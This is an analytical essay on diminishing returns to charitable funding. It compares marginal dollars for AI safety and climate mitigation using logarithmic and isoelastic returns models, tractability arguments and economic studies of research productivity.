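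Tractability varies little in this model. Raising the upper limit from ten times the spending so far to a million times cuts tractability only by a factor of six, because it depends on the logarithm of that limit. Cotton-Barratt concludes that tractability may matter less than the other two factors. He makes exceptions for problems that are probably impossible, like building a perpetual motion machine, and for those that nobody could solve soon, like sending people to other stars.

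He expects his modelling assumptions to introduce an error of perhaps a factor of two or three in most cases. That is tolerable when the funding ratio is 20, but it could remove most or all of the advantage at the ratios of 3–10 expected for 2026.

### A field of many separate problems

Most causes consist of many problems, and solving one of them still does some good. Cotton-Barratt therefore extends the argument to whole areas of work, such as a research field or a campaign for several related policies. He makes three assumptions:

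- The problems' difficulties spread fairly smoothly over several factors of ten.
- The benefit of solving a problem has no significant correlation with its difficulty.
- No single problem is worth far more than all the others.

Suppose a field has 20 problems that cost about $1 million each, 20 that cost about $10 million and 20 that cost about $100 million, all equally valuable. If people solve the cheapest first, the first 20 cost $20 million, the next 20 another $200 million and the last 20 another $2 billion. Each step adds 20 solved problems, while total spending rises about tenfold, from $20 million to $220 million to $2.22 billion. The number of problems solved therefore grows roughly with the logarithm of spending, even if everyone knows in advance what each problem costs.

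People rarely work strictly from the easiest problem to the hardest, so Cotton-Barratt also considers two extremes. People with perfect knowledge would start with the problems that have the best ratio of benefit to cost. If costs vary much more widely than benefits, these ratios also spread over several factors of ten, and the same reasoning gives roughly logarithmic returns in the middle of the range. People with no knowledge would divide their money equally among all the unsolved problems. He expects real fields to fall between these extremes.

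#### The spreadsheet examples

Cotton-Barratt tried the parallel method on a spreadsheet, using a hypothetical field of 100 equally valuable problems. The easiest costs 1 unit to solve, and each one after that costs 5% more than the one before, up to 125 units for the hardest. Solving all of them takes about 2,610 units. His own total of 2,484 leaves out the hardest problem. Working from the easiest up is also the best order, since the benefits are equal.

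| Units spent | Problems solved, easiest first | Problems solved, all in parallel |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 49 | 16 |
| 1,000 | 80 | 58 |
| 2,000 | 94 | 81 |

Under logarithmic returns, the value of the next unit would fall by a factor of 5 between 200 and 1,000 units, and by a factor of 2 between 1,000 and 2,000. Working on the problems from easiest to hardest comes close to this, with factors of 4.6 and 2.0. Working on them all in parallel gives factors of only about 4 and 1.4.

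The returns fall more slowly because fewer problems share the money over time. After 1,000 units, 42 problems remain, and each gets 1/42 of every new unit. After 2,000 units, 19 remain, and each gets 1/19. This concentration partly offsets the greater difficulty of the remaining problems. The slower decline is not a reason to prefer the parallel method, which has solved fewer problems at every stage in the table.

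Cotton-Barratt then doubled the number of problems to 200, again with each 5% harder than the last. Between 1,000 and 2,000 units, the value of the next unit now fell by a factor of 1.9, close to the factor of 2 expected under logarithmic returns. The result changed because the larger field is at a much earlier stage when it has received 2,000 units, which is less than 1% of the roughly 346,000 it could ever absorb, compared with 77% for the smaller field.

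He suspects the slower fall is mostly an artefact of the model. A fixed list of problems might describe something like the classification of finite simple groups in mathematics, but in most fields, work on old questions adds new ones to the list. That seems true of AI safety, where researchers have had more to study with each new generation of AI models.

#### If the assumptions are a little wrong

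Cotton-Barratt notes that the simplest breakthroughs sometimes bring the biggest benefits. If a problem ten times as hard is typically worth half as much, each tenfold increase in a field's spending cuts marginal value by a factor of 20, compared with 10 under logarithmic returns. If the harder problem is typically worth twice as much, the factor is only 5.

These curves are isoelastic, meaning that marginal value is proportional to funding raised to the power −η, where η (eta) measures how fast marginal value falls. η is 0 if marginal value doesn't fall at all and 1 for logarithmic returns. Even a modest link between benefit and difficulty changes η, to about 1.3 when the harder problem is worth half as much and about 0.7 when it is worth twice as much.

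The spacing of the difficulties also matters. In Cotton-Barratt's spreadsheet, each problem costs a fixed percentage more than the last, so costs grow exponentially along the list. In *NOVA*, Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026) study a case in which costs grow more slowly. An AI system generates candidate discoveries, checks them, and trains on the ones that pass. The chance of generating the r-th easiest discovery is proportional to 1 over a power of r.

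As long as the training keeps the system exploring, the cost of making D different discoveries grows as D raised to that same power. If the power is 2, doubling the number of discoveries quadruples the cost. Discoveries then grow with the square root of spending, and η is 0.5 if all discoveries are equally valuable. For any power above 1, η is below 1, so marginal returns fall more slowly than on a logarithmic curve.

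### Opportunities that follow a Pareto distribution

A funder can also consider grants instead of problems, ranking every possible way of spending a dollar from most to least cost-effective and funding from the top. Marginal value is then the cost-effectiveness of the last grant made, so the returns curve depends only on how much money the field can absorb at each level of cost-effectiveness.

Suppose these opportunities follow a Pareto distribution. The total amount F that a funder can spend on grants doing at least q units of good per dollar is then

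F = C × q^(−α)

where C is a constant and α (alpha) is the tail index. A high α means that good opportunities are rare and mediocre ones plentiful. A funder who has spent F, starting with the best, has worked down to the level q that satisfies this equation. Solving for q gives

marginal value = q = (F/C)^(−1/α)

This is an isoelastic curve with η = 1/α. Returns are logarithmic only if α is exactly 1.

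Imagine a field with room for $10 million of grants that do at least 100 units of good per dollar. The tail index determines how much more money it can take if the funder lowers the bar to 10 units:

| Tail index α | Total room at 10 units per dollar or better | η |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $32 million | 2 |
| 1 | $100 million | 1 |
| 2 | $1 billion | 0.5 |

Funders use different values. In 2021, Coefficient Giving modelled the returns to GiveWell's grants with an η of 0.375, which corresponds to an α of about 2.7. It has described logarithmic returns as its default for grantmaking in general, citing Cotton-Barratt's model.

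#### Which distribution suits research?

Cotton-Barratt discussed this derivation on the Effective Altruism Forum with the person who posted it. He first thought they had started from different distributions, because he had spread difficulties evenly on a logarithmic scale and the other writer had used a Pareto distribution. The other writer replied that the 100-problem example is itself a Pareto distribution with α = 1, and Cotton-Barratt agreed.

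The spreadsheet numbers support this. If solving each problem is worth 1, the problems that return at least 0.1 per unit are those that cost 10 units or less. The 48 such problems cost 188 units in total. Lowering the minimum return tenfold to 0.01 includes every problem that costs up to 100 units and raises the total to 2,041 units, about 11 times as much. If α were exactly 1, the total would be 10 times as much.

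The two didn't settle which distribution suits research. Cotton-Barratt still leaned towards an even spread on a logarithmic scale for the difficulty of finding important breakthroughs. He thought something like the Pareto distribution might fit opportunities to fund research, because there could be a great deal of mediocre research to fund, especially if a funder advertises that it is willing to pay. This would suggest an α above 1 and returns that fall more slowly than logarithmically. He also suggested that donors may have already taken all the best opportunities, leaving a next tier that are about equally good, in which case marginal value would hardly fall at first. The author had no view on which distributions are realistic and left that to people who work on particular causes.

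The derivation shows that a donor needs to know how much more room for funding appears as the bar drops, but it gives no reason to expect α to be 1.

#### Paying for many attempts

The tail of a distribution also matters when a funder pays for many attempts at the same thing and keeps only the best. The Effective Altruism Forum post *better than logarithmic returns to reasoning*, which is about the value of thinking longer, proves that for distributions without heavy tails, the expected quality of the best of n attempts grows at most in proportion to ln n. It grows even more slowly for a normal distribution, where the best of 10 draws is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 about 2.5, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2. With a heavy-tailed distribution, it can grow faster than ln n because larger samples keep turning up results far better than any before them,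 though the funder still has to be able to recognise those results.

*Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2023) offers another way around the limit. It treats new ideas as combinations of existing ones and shows that economic growth can then be exponential without a Pareto distribution. If each new ingredient doubles the number of possible combinations, ln n rises by the same amount with every ingredient. Where combinations are easy to try, logarithmic returns to attempts become constant returns to ingredients. A grant that adds a widely useful tool or dataset to a field might work this way, but paying for one more attempt of the same kind would not.

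### Expected returns and observed returns

In the single-problem model, spending achieves nothing until it reaches D and solves the whole problem, so nobody ever observes a logarithmic curve. The curve describes what economists call ex ante returns, the results a funder should expect beforehand, averaged over all the values that D might have. The field model is a stronger claim, because it implies that ex post returns, measured by looking back on what a field spent and achieved, will also be roughly logarithmic.

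Twenty years of failed fusion research wouldn't refute the single-problem model, which always allowed for a high D, but records of a field's spending and results can test the field model. In *Part 4*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) makes a first comparison with data such as drug approvals.

In a later forum comment, Cotton-Barratt called the logarithmic model "essentially an ignorance prior", meaning a starting assumption for someone who knows almost nothing about a problem. He wrote that people who understand a problem's structure can depart from the model. With a pandemic vaccine, for example, everyone could see that the first few million dollars would not be enough. He added that early spending may still help by attracting later money, which could make expected returns roughly logarithmic again. Some problems that people solve through many small contributions do turn out to have logarithmic returns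 after the fact, but he considers them a much smaller class.

The argument from funding ratios therefore supports only a modest claim. A donor who knows nothing about either cause except its funding can reasonably guess that the next dollar does more good in the smaller one. But stating that guess as "20 times as much good" makes it look like a measurement. The donor should revise it in light of any real information about what climate or AI safety grants achieve, and plenty is available for both causes.

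### Where the derivations break

The logarithmic formula cannot hold down to zero funding. As F approaches zero, ln F falls without limit, so the formula implies that the first dollars a field received did an infinite amount of good. The same is true of any isoelastic curve with η of 1 or more. The single-problem model avoids this by starting at a, the smallest amount that might plausibly be enough.

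Just above that minimum, returns may not be logarithmic. Cotton-Barratt describes a project that combines a part of unknown difficulty with routine work that costs 1,000 units. The total cost must be above 1,000, and much of the probability may lie only slightly above it, so the first few hundred units after that could be worth far more than a logarithmic curve suggests. Returns in young fields may also differ for other reasons. Wagner-Döbler found that a square-root law fitted the early phases of 19th-century mathematics and physics better than a logarithmic one.

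At the upper end of the cost range, people may have a slow but reliable method to fall back on. If that method costs 100,000 units, the problem cannot cost more than that, and there is a large chance it will cost exactly that much. Returns can be roughly logarithmic while researchers look for a shortcut, but the last spending before 100,000 units is then much more valuable than the logarithmic curve implies. In a field with many problems, the upper limit is reached when no problems are left to solve.

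According to Cotton-Barratt, an advantage of the logarithmic assumption is that donors can use it without knowing how far along a field is. The drawback is that a donor who relies on it gets no warning when the field is near its beginning or end.

The field model fails in the middle of the range if one discovery is worth far more than the others. Suppose that one of the 100 problems on the spreadsheet, the 60th in order of difficulty, is worth 200 times as much as each of the others. Someone working from the easiest up would have achieved 20% of the total good after 59 problems and 87% after 60, a jump that no smooth curve describes. For fields that might be like this, Cotton-Barratt suggests going back to the single-problem model or combining the two. Some people think AI safety is such a field, with one central technical problem that matters more than everything else. For them, returns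 are logarithmic only ex ante, and only to the extent that they don't know how hard the central problem is.

This reasoning about unknown difficulty doesn't apply to work of known cost. Cotton-Barratt's example is handing out insecticide-treated bednets against malaria, where people already know roughly what each net costs and achieves. The millionth net may do about as much good as the thousandth, and marginal value falls only when the places with the most malaria have enough nets. Getting efficient fans into more Indian homes is closer to this than to a search for a breakthrough. For such programmes, a donor can estimate the value of the next dollar from prices and results, without assuming logarithmic returns.

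## What a tenfold or hundredfold gap implies for the next dollar

For a donor who accepts logarithmic returns, turning a funding ratio into a ratio of marginal values takes one line of algebra. Let x be the money a cause receives in a year, and let k now stand for importance and tractability together, the product V × k of the earlier formulas. Total good is then k ln(x) plus a constant, and marginal value is k/x. Dividing the marginal value of AI safety by that of climate mitigation gives

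advantage of AI safety = R × (k for AI safety ÷ k for climate)

where the advantage is how many times as much good the next dollar does in AI safety. The ratio alone settles nothing. At a funding ratio of 25, the next dollar still does twice as much good in climate if k is 50 times as large there.

Estimates of k can go wrong if importance and tractability are linked. Suppose a problem is equally likely to be severe and hard to solve or mild and easy to solve. If it is severe, solving it is worth 100 units and each doubling of funding solves 1% of it, so a doubling is worth 1 unit. If it is mild, solving it is worth 1 unit and each doubling solves 50% of it, so a doubling is worth half a unit. The average value of a doubling is therefore 0.75 units. Multiplying the average importance (50.5) by the average tractability (25.5%) instead gives 12.9, which is about 17 times too high. This mistake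 is a danger in AI safety because people who expect the worst from AI often also expect the problem to be very hard.

The formula also leaves out labour. *A formalization of negelectness and it's implications*, a short essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a hypothetical example in which the malaria net field has 100 units of money and 10 of labour, and the carbon emissions field has 30 of each. Output in both fields depends equally on money and labour. Under the essay's formula, an extra unit of money adds about 16 units of output in malaria nets and 50 in carbon emissions, while an extra unit of labour adds 158 in malaria nets and 50 in carbon emissions. So a large funding ratio may be a better reason to donate to AI safety than to take a job there.

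### If marginal value falls faster or slower than funding rises

On a general isoelastic curve, marginal value is k ÷ x^η, and the advantage is R^η times the ratio of the two k's. With equal k, it comes to:

| Funding ratio | η = 0.375 | η = 1 (logarithmic) | η = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.4 | 10 | 32 |
| 25 | 3.3 | 25 | 125 |
| 100 | 5.6 | 100 | 1,000 |

*Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility* notes that Coefficient Giving used η = 0.375 for GiveWell's grants. That value describes a field with plenty of decent grants just below the best ones. A funder who accepts grants a tenth as cost-effective can spend 464 times as much, compared with only 4.6 times as much at η = 1.5.

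At a ratio of 25, moving from the left column to the right changes the answer by a factor of 37. Raising the ratio from 10 to 100 changes it by a factor of 2.4 if η is 0.375. A donor who has spent a week refining the funding totals would probably have done better studying the returns curve. If η is as low as 0.375, even a hundredfold gap gives AI safety less than a sixfold advantage, and a fairly ordinary disagreement about k could cancel it.

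"Equal k" here means that the two causes lie on the same curve, so climate would offer today's AI safety returns if it had today's AI safety budget. Doubling each budget does equal good only when η is 1. At η = 0.375 and a budget ratio of 25, doubling the climate budget does 7.5 times as much good as doubling the AI safety budget, so AI safety's advantage per dollar is 3.3-fold, down from 25-fold at η = 1.

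A donor who had measured importance and tractability for both causes at their present budgets would not need η. The three-factor identity holds on any smooth curve, so multiplying those measurements by R would correctly compare the value of the next dollar in each cause. Nearly all donors lack such measurements, and the table is meant for them.

### Gifts large enough to move the curve

A gift of g dollars raises a field's funding from x to x + g, and under logarithmic returns it adds k ln(1 + g/x) units of good. Take AI safety at $0.57 billion, its 2025 total, and climate at $15 billion, the middle of ClimateWorks' range for 2024. With equal k, the first dollar does 26 times as much good in AI safety. Larger gifts do less well:

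| Size of gift | Average advantage over the same gift to climate | Advantage of the last dollar over the next dollar to climate |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 26 | 26 |
| $100 million | 24 | 22 |
| $1 billion | 16 | 10 |
| $2 billion | 12 | 6 |
| $10 billion | 6 | 1.4 |

Most donors give too little to need to consider how their own gift changes the value of the next dollar. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) describes a $143,000 grant that got the research group Timaeus started in August 2023. A grant of that size is 0.025% of the field's 2025 budget and has almost no effect on marginal value. Timaeus later merged with Resolution, which received $160 million from Coefficient Giving. That is 28% of the 2025 budget, and on a logarithmic curve the average dollar of such a grant does 12% less good than the first. For a $2 billion gift, the difference is 57%.

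The amount of funding AI safety already has matters as much as the size of the gift. If that funding reaches the $1.85 billion that the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* forecasts for 2026 and climate giving stays level, the first extra dollar to AI safety has an 8-fold advantage over one to climate, and a $2 billion gift has an average advantage of about 6-fold.

A steeper curve gives small donors a stronger case for choosing AI safety over climate, but AI safety's advantage also shrinks faster as a gift grows. At η = 0.375, the advantage of a $2 billion gift falls from 3.4 on the first dollar to 2.5 on average. At η = 1.5, it falls from 135 to 45.

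If annual spending determines marginal value, a rich donor can avoid part of the loss by giving slowly. Paying out $2 billion at $200 million a year keeps the average advantage near 23, provided other funders' giving stays level for the decade. If marginal value instead depends on a field's total funding to date, spreading the money out doesn't reduce the loss.

A funder can also overestimate the advantage of its next dollar by looking at its past giving. Coefficient Giving supplied $409 million of the 2025 total for AI safety, and everyone else supplied $157 million. If k is equal in both fields, Coefficient Giving's $409 million, added to the $157 million from others, did about 48 times as much good as it would have done in climate. Its next dollar would do about 26 times as much good as a dollar in climate, and this lower figure is the one that matters for its future grants.

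#### Why small and large donors can disagree

Two donors who agree on all the facts, including that k is 15 times as large for climate as for AI safety, can both be right to choose different causes if their budgets differ. Giving $1,000 to AI safety raises the logarithm of the field's funding 26 times as much as giving it to climate would. Because 26 is more than 15, a donor with $1,000 gives it all to AI safety, where it does about 1.75 times as much good. For $2 billion the ratio is only 12, so a donor who has to pick a single cause picks climate.

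The billionaire does better still by splitting the money. AI safety should get the first dollars until its marginal value falls to climate's, and the two causes should split each dollar after that. Here that means $528 million for AI safety and $1.47 billion for climate, which does 10% more good than giving everything to climate and 37% more than giving everything to AI safety.

Small donors have no such reason to split. Their gifts leave both marginal values almost unchanged, so the good they do rises roughly linearly with the amount they give to each cause. As a commenter on *Pragmatic Bayesian diversification of giving* points out, maximising something linear leads to a corner solution, with all the money in one place. Even if they are uncertain about k, donors who want to do the most expected good should give the whole $1,000 to the cause that seems better in expectation.

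### The best split of a total budget

Now imagine one person in charge of all the philanthropic money in both causes, a total of B. As long as k/x is higher in AI safety than in climate, moving a dollar from climate to AI safety does more good than harm. The gains run out when k/x is the same in both, and at that point

money for AI safety = B × k for AI safety ÷ (k for AI safety + k for climate)

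Under logarithmic returns, each cause should receive money in proportion to its k. AI safety now has 3.7% of the $15.57 billion total, and climate has 96.3%. That split is right only if k is 26 times as large for climate, meaning that doubling the climate budget would do 26 times as much good as doubling the AI safety budget. If k were equal, each cause should get $7.8 billion. Climate's budget would fall by almost half, and AI safety's would double nearly four times. If k were four times as large for AI safety, it should get 80% of the money, or $12.5 billion.

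Donors who doubt that k is 26 times as large for climate as for AI safety have good reason to think AI safety is underfunded relative to climate. The case is weaker if returns fall more slowly. On an isoelastic curve, the best split gives each cause money in proportion to k^(1/η). At η = 0.375, today's split is right if k is 3.4 times as large for climate, which is much easier to believe. At η = 1.5, k would have to be 135 times as large.

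When k is uncertain, the split should depend on its expected value, not on the chance that a cause is the best one. Suppose k is certain to be 10 for climate, while for AI safety it has a 10% chance of being 100 and a 90% chance of being zero. Climate has a 90% chance of being the better cause, but the expected value of k is 10 for both, so the best split is half and half.

The rule also holds if the good done in the two causes multiplies instead of adding up, as it might if a stable climate were worth little in a world that AI had wrecked. *When causes multiply* considers this case, in which the best split follows the ratio of the causes' output elasticities. A cause's output elasticity is the percentage improvement in the overall outcome from giving that cause 1% more money. This is the same problem with elasticities in place of k, because the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms.

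### How much can tractability differ between causes?

If differences in k were usually small, the funding ratio would decide most comparisons. Thomas Kwa argues in *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* that tractability, at least, varies less than people suppose. In Kwa's baseline case, doubling the resources spent on a problem solves 10% of it in expectation. If a problem is ten times less tractable, solving 10% of it takes ten doublings, or about a thousand times the resources. Kwa thinks that much effort would solve more than 10% of almost any problem that is solvable in theory. If a problem is ten times more tractable than the baseline, a single doubling solves all of it, and people seldom find an important and neglected problem that easy. One doubling would therefore solve between 1% and 100% of most problems.

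Kwa's hundredfold range for tractability is wider than the funding gap, so climate could still be the better cause. As a rough illustration, suppose the causes are equally important and a donor knows only that the tractability of each lies within Kwa's range, with every tenfold step equally likely. There is then a 4% chance that climate is tractable enough to cancel a funding ratio of 26. The chance is 15% at a ratio of 8 and 29% at a ratio of 3. Kwa was answering people who accept that one cause is 300 times as large as another but suppose that it may be 100 times less tractable. The post is therefore less useful to someone who relies on the funding ratio than to someone who thinks AI risk is far more important than climate change.

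#### Problems outside the range

Kwa allows for several exceptions, some of which may apply here. The laws of physics may make a problem impossible, or nobody may know how to approach it. Kwa quotes the mathematician Richard Hamming, who said that Bell Labs never worked on time travel, teleportation or antigravity while he was there, even though success would have guaranteed a Nobel Prize, because nobody had a way to begin. A commenter adds that Rob Bensinger has described the Machine Intelligence Research Institute as seeing no promising approach to the core problem of AI risk. Most people who fund the field evidently disagree, but if that view is right, k for technical AI safety could be far below anything in Kwa's range, and a funding ratio of 26 would not make up for it.

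Problems with linear costs are another exception. An example is a backyard full of trash that a crew removes one truckload at a time. For these problems, Kwa recommends ignoring neglectedness and directly estimating what share of the problem a dollar solves. One reader objected that only so many trucks fit in a backyard, so returns diminish even here if the crew is in a hurry. That seems right, but it concerns how fast money is spent rather than how much, and a patient crew would still pay about the same for the last truckload as for the first.

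Tractability can also be zero or negative. Another commenter reports that Luke Muehlhauser, a grantmaker in AI governance, said almost all the interventions he looks into are as likely to do harm as good. A donor who picked such projects at random could have a k near zero, though it could be higher if the good outcomes are larger than the harmful ones. Multiplying a k near zero by 26 wouldn't help much. Choosing grants carefully matters more in a field like this than the funding ratio does.

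#### Does the argument assume its conclusion?

One reader asked whether Kwa had assumed the conclusion by supposing that each doubling of funding solves a similar fraction of the problem. Kwa answered that the assumption is that a single problem's tractability stays roughly constant as its funding grows, while the conclusion is about differences between problems.

The answer is fair, but it still depends heavily on the assumption of logarithmic returns. The upper end of the range is safe, since nobody can solve more than 100% of a problem. The lower end comes from a judgement about a thousandfold increase in resources, and only that assumption connects the judgement to the next doubling. If η were 0.5, progress would grow with the square root of spending, and the first of ten doublings would bring 1.3% of the total progress instead of 10%. A thousandfold effort could then still solve 10%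 of a problem, as Kwa expects, but the next doubling would solve only 0.13% of it instead of 1%.

Some commenters tried to defend the lower end without the logarithm. One imagined a high-school student who has spent 100 hours on a mathematics problem of unknown difficulty, and argued that the chance of solving it in the next 100 hours is surely below 100% and probably above 1%, because the student may hit on some trick. Another thought a chance below 1% was reasonable if the student had tried every available tool and couldn't learn new ones. AI safety researchers can learn new methods, and new AI models keep giving them things to try, so the first commenter's more hopeful estimate seems to fit their situation better.

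Another commenter suspected that the range is narrow partly because people tend to define problems so that they are mostly unsolved but not hopeless. Fewer than 10% of people are undernourished, for example, yet nobody calls world hunger 90% solved. Changing the definition doesn't change the good done per dollar, as long as the problem's importance changes with it.

A donor who redefines a problem and then treats the hundredfold range in tractability as a rule can overestimate the value of the next dollar. Widening "prevent AI from causing a catastrophe" to "make the whole future with AI go as well as possible" might multiply importance by 1,000. If the donor assumes that tractability has fallen by at most a factor of 100, the next dollar looks at least ten times as good, even though it would pay for the same grant. The same error can occur in climate philanthropy, where "stop dangerous warming"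 and "build a fair and clean world economy" could describe the same donation.

### What six doublings should have bought

AI safety funding grew from about $9 million in 2017 to $566 million in 2025, a factor of about 63, or about six doublings. Starting from the $10.5 million forecast for 2017 that AI Impacts reposted gives 5.8 doublings. Both starting figures include company spending but the 2025 total doesn't, so philanthropy alone must have doubled more times than this.

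Under logarithmic returns, the last of these doublings achieved no more than the first, though it cost an extra $283 million a year, compared with $9 million for the first. If Kwa's baseline of 10% per doubling applied to AI safety, six doublings would have solved about 60% of the problem, which hardly anyone in the field would claim. At the bottom of Kwa's range, they would have solved 6%.

The model also implies that the marginal dollar did 63 times as much good in 2017 as in 2025. With an η of 0.375 the factor would be 4.7, and with an η of 1.5 it would be 500. These predictions differ so much that even a crude comparison of the last grants funders approved in each year could rule some out. But Cotton-Barratt claims logarithmic returns only for the central range of a field's growth, and a field with $9 million a year may not have reached that range.

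No one has made such a comparison, and it would be hard to do well. Even the funding totals are uncertain. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* counts $111 million for 2024, while the partial total from funders' own figures is about $245 million. Depending on which total is used, funding has doubled 3.6 or 4.8 times since 2017. The same post estimates that four AI companies contributed work worth about $32 million a year, with a range of $19–54 million, and it cites a rough estimate that universities contribute about as much as the effective altruism movement. Philanthropic totals exclude these contributions, but any measure of the field's results would include them.

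Funding and results don't always rise together either. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a study of the field's grants and publications on the forum LessWrong, finds that interpretability, which tries to explain what goes on inside AI models, drew about 37 times as much scientific attention as its roughly $1 million in grants would predict. Governance had fewer publications than its funding would predict. The study also finds that government funding overtook philanthropy around 2023 and that investors put about $268 million into safety startups. Crediting all the progress since then to doublings of philanthropic funding would therefore overestimate k, perhaps by a lot.

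Work also lags behind the grants that pay for it. AI Impacts assumes that researchers spent none of the Future of Life Institute's 2015 grants that year, 37% in 2016, 31% in 2017 and the rest later. The field's budget more than doubled between 2024 and 2025, so most of the results visible in 2025 came from much smaller budgets.

Success stories are no substitute for a count of results. Manifund presents the $143,000 for Timaeus as one of its early grants that worked out. It may well have been an excellent grant, but Manifund chose it as an example because it went well, and the $160 million that followed is further funding and doesn't measure results. The problem has also grown as AI systems have become more capable, so researchers could have achieved more with every doubling of funding and still be no closer to solving it. In that case, the share of the problem solved is a poor measure of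 what the money bought.

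## What studies of research spending show about diminishing returns

AI safety has a short record, and its results are hard to count. Older fields have decades of data on spending and results, which economists have used to study computer chips, crops, drugs and university laboratories. Nearly all of these studies show diminishing returns of some kind, but they imply very different values of η. Much of the difference comes from what each study counts as a result.

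### Cotton-Barratt's comparison with data

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *The law of logarithmic returns*, supports his theoretical model with evidence on drug approvals, experience curves, quality of life and the history of research. In *Estimating the cost-effectiveness of research*, a guide to his articles on the subject, he writes that some examples suggest logarithmic returns are often a reasonable first approximation. He adds that having both theory and evidence makes him more confident in the rule.

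"Roughly logarithmic" is not precise enough for the argument from funding ratios. An η of 0.7 and an η of 1.3 could both look roughly logarithmic on a chart, but at a funding ratio of 25, the first gives AI safety an advantage of about 10 and the second an advantage of about 66.

Experience curves also show that the measured rate of diminishing returns depends on the units. These curves track the cost of making a product, which often falls by a similar percentage each time total production doubles. Suppose a $100 device gets 20% cheaper with each doubling, so that its cost falls to $80, then $64, then $51. Returns are logarithmic if progress is measured by the percentage fall in cost, since that is the same for every doubling. In dollars, the savings shrink from $20 to $16 to $13, and η is about 1.3.

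### Why steady progress looks logarithmic

Many fields have made fairly steady progress while their budgets grew exponentially. Suppose a field makes ten discoveries every decade and doubles its spending each time:

| Decade | Spent in the decade ($m) | Total spent ($m) | Total discoveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 10 |
| 2 | 200 | 300 | 20 |
| 3 | 400 | 700 | 30 |
| 4 | 800 | 1,500 | 40 |
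| 5 | 1,600 | 3,100 | 50 |

After the first few decades, the field gains ten more discoveries each time total spending roughly doubles, as it would under logarithmic returns. The same pattern appears whenever results arrive at a steady rate and spending grows exponentially, because time is then proportional to the logarithm of spending, and so is the number of results.

But the table doesn't show what the money achieved. Perhaps the field made the easy discoveries first, in which case returns are logarithmic. Perhaps progress depended on something the field couldn't buy, such as faster computers, and it would have made ten discoveries a decade on $100 million, so the later increases achieved nothing. Or perhaps discoveries became more expensive for reasons unrelated to past spending, such as stricter safety rules. In that case, doubling the budget in the fifth decade might have produced 20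 discoveries instead of ten, and more funding would not have lowered marginal value.

The history of a single field isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations. Researchers need to compare people or fields with different budgets at the same time, or study a sudden change in funding, such as the doubling of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) budget.

### Chips, crops and the whole economy

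The best-known example of steady progress is Moore's law, which says that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) compares this growth with research spending by 30 semiconductor firms and 11 firms that make their equipment. The paper divides the spending by the wages of highly educated workers to estimate how many researchers it could have paid for. That number was 18 times as high in 2014 as in 1971. It doubled about every ten years, so each doubling of research effort came with about five doublings of transistors per chip.

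The factor of 18 depends on whose research is counted. Weighting each firm's spending by the share of its patents that concern semiconductors lowers it to 8, and one of the broader measures raises it to 26. Counting only Intel gives 347, but Intel did just 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971, so this figure mostly reflects Intel's own growth. A donor who tried to measure AI safety's returns from the grants of one fast-growing funder would have the same problem.

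Bloom and colleagues find that research effort across the US economy has grown 23-fold since the 1930s, while productivity growth has fallen by a little under half. Each unit of research effort therefore adds about a fortieth as much growth as it did then. The science and technology blog Nintil cites a later study by Boeing and Hünermund that applied the same approach outside the US.

Clancy acknowledges exceptions to diminishing returns in the title of *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*. Bloom and colleagues tracked 469 companies over three decades and compared their sales growth with their research effort. Research productivity fell ninefold on average but rose in 12% of the companies. In two categories of cancer research, productivity rose substantially between 1975 and the mid-1980s before falling. A young field like AI safety could be in a similar early phase, when each additional dollar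 does more good than the one before.

#### From research productivity to η

Bloom and colleagues discuss these cases using a standard equation from growth economics:

growth rate of A = α × A^(−β) × S

A is the level of the technology, such as transistors per chip or bushels of corn per acre. S is research effort, α is a constant, and β measures how much harder each percentage improvement becomes as A rises. Solving the equation gives

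A^β = α × β × X + a constant

where X is all research effort to date. Once X is large enough for the constant not to matter, A is proportional to X^(1/β), and every doubling of X raises A by the same percentage. Returns are therefore logarithmic for anyone who values equal percentage improvements equally, whatever the value of β. For someone who values A itself, such as the number of bushels, η is 1 − 1/β.

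Applying this to the values of β that Bloom and colleagues report gives:

| Case | β | Rise in A when total research doubles | η if good is proportional to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | 0.2 | 32-fold | −4 |
| US economy | 3.4 | 23% | 0.71 |
| Wheat | 3.7–6.8 | 11–21% | 0.73–0.85 |
| Soybeans | 3.8–6.3 | 12–20% | 0.74–0.84 |
| Corn | 4.5–7.2 | 10–17% | 0.78–0.86 |

The ranges for crops come from two ways of counting research. The table leaves out cotton because its research productivity fell on one count and rose on the other.

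A negative η means that marginal value rises with funding. For chips, the same data therefore give logarithmic returns when progress is measured in percentages and steeply increasing returns when it is measured in transistors. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a short commentary on the paper, objects to the percentage measure. After 25 doublings, a chip is about 32 million times as dense as in the early 1970s, so the next doubling adds 32 million times as many transistors as the first, and needing more researchers to do this is to be expected. Bloom and colleagues partly concede the point, writing that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" might have been a more accurate title. For a donor, the right measure depends on what the transistors are worth to people. A computer with twice as many is rarely twice as useful, which is a reason to prefer something closer to the percentage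 measure.

The case for counting absolute gains is stronger for corn, because an extra bushel feeds as many people whether yields are high or low. According to an essay published by the OECD, US agricultural research was roughly constant between 1980 and 2008. Corn yields rose by about 1.5 bushels per acre each year over the same period. Annual growth slowed from 1.5% to 1.0% only because the same gain was a smaller share of a higher yield. Measured in bushels, each year of research achieved as much as the last, so η was 0.

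That is far below the 0.78–0.86 in the table. Both estimates measure corn in bushels, so the difference must come mainly from the research figures. The slowdown in yield growth alone would lower research productivity by about 1.4% a year. Bloom and colleagues report that it fell 6–10% a year between 1969 and 2009, so most of the fall must reflect rising research effort. They count spending aimed at improving corn yields, which can grow quickly even when total agricultural research does not.

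These values of η also depend on the equation being right. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey of research methods, describes a common approach that divides the growth rate of output by the growth rate of inputs. For chips, this gives about 35% ÷ 7%, or 5, which is 1/β. A ratio of two trends can always produce a value for β, but it can't show whether the returns curve has the assumed shape. Other researchers estimate the relationship with regressions, which can make more use of fluctuations in the data.

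#### Total research or this year's budget

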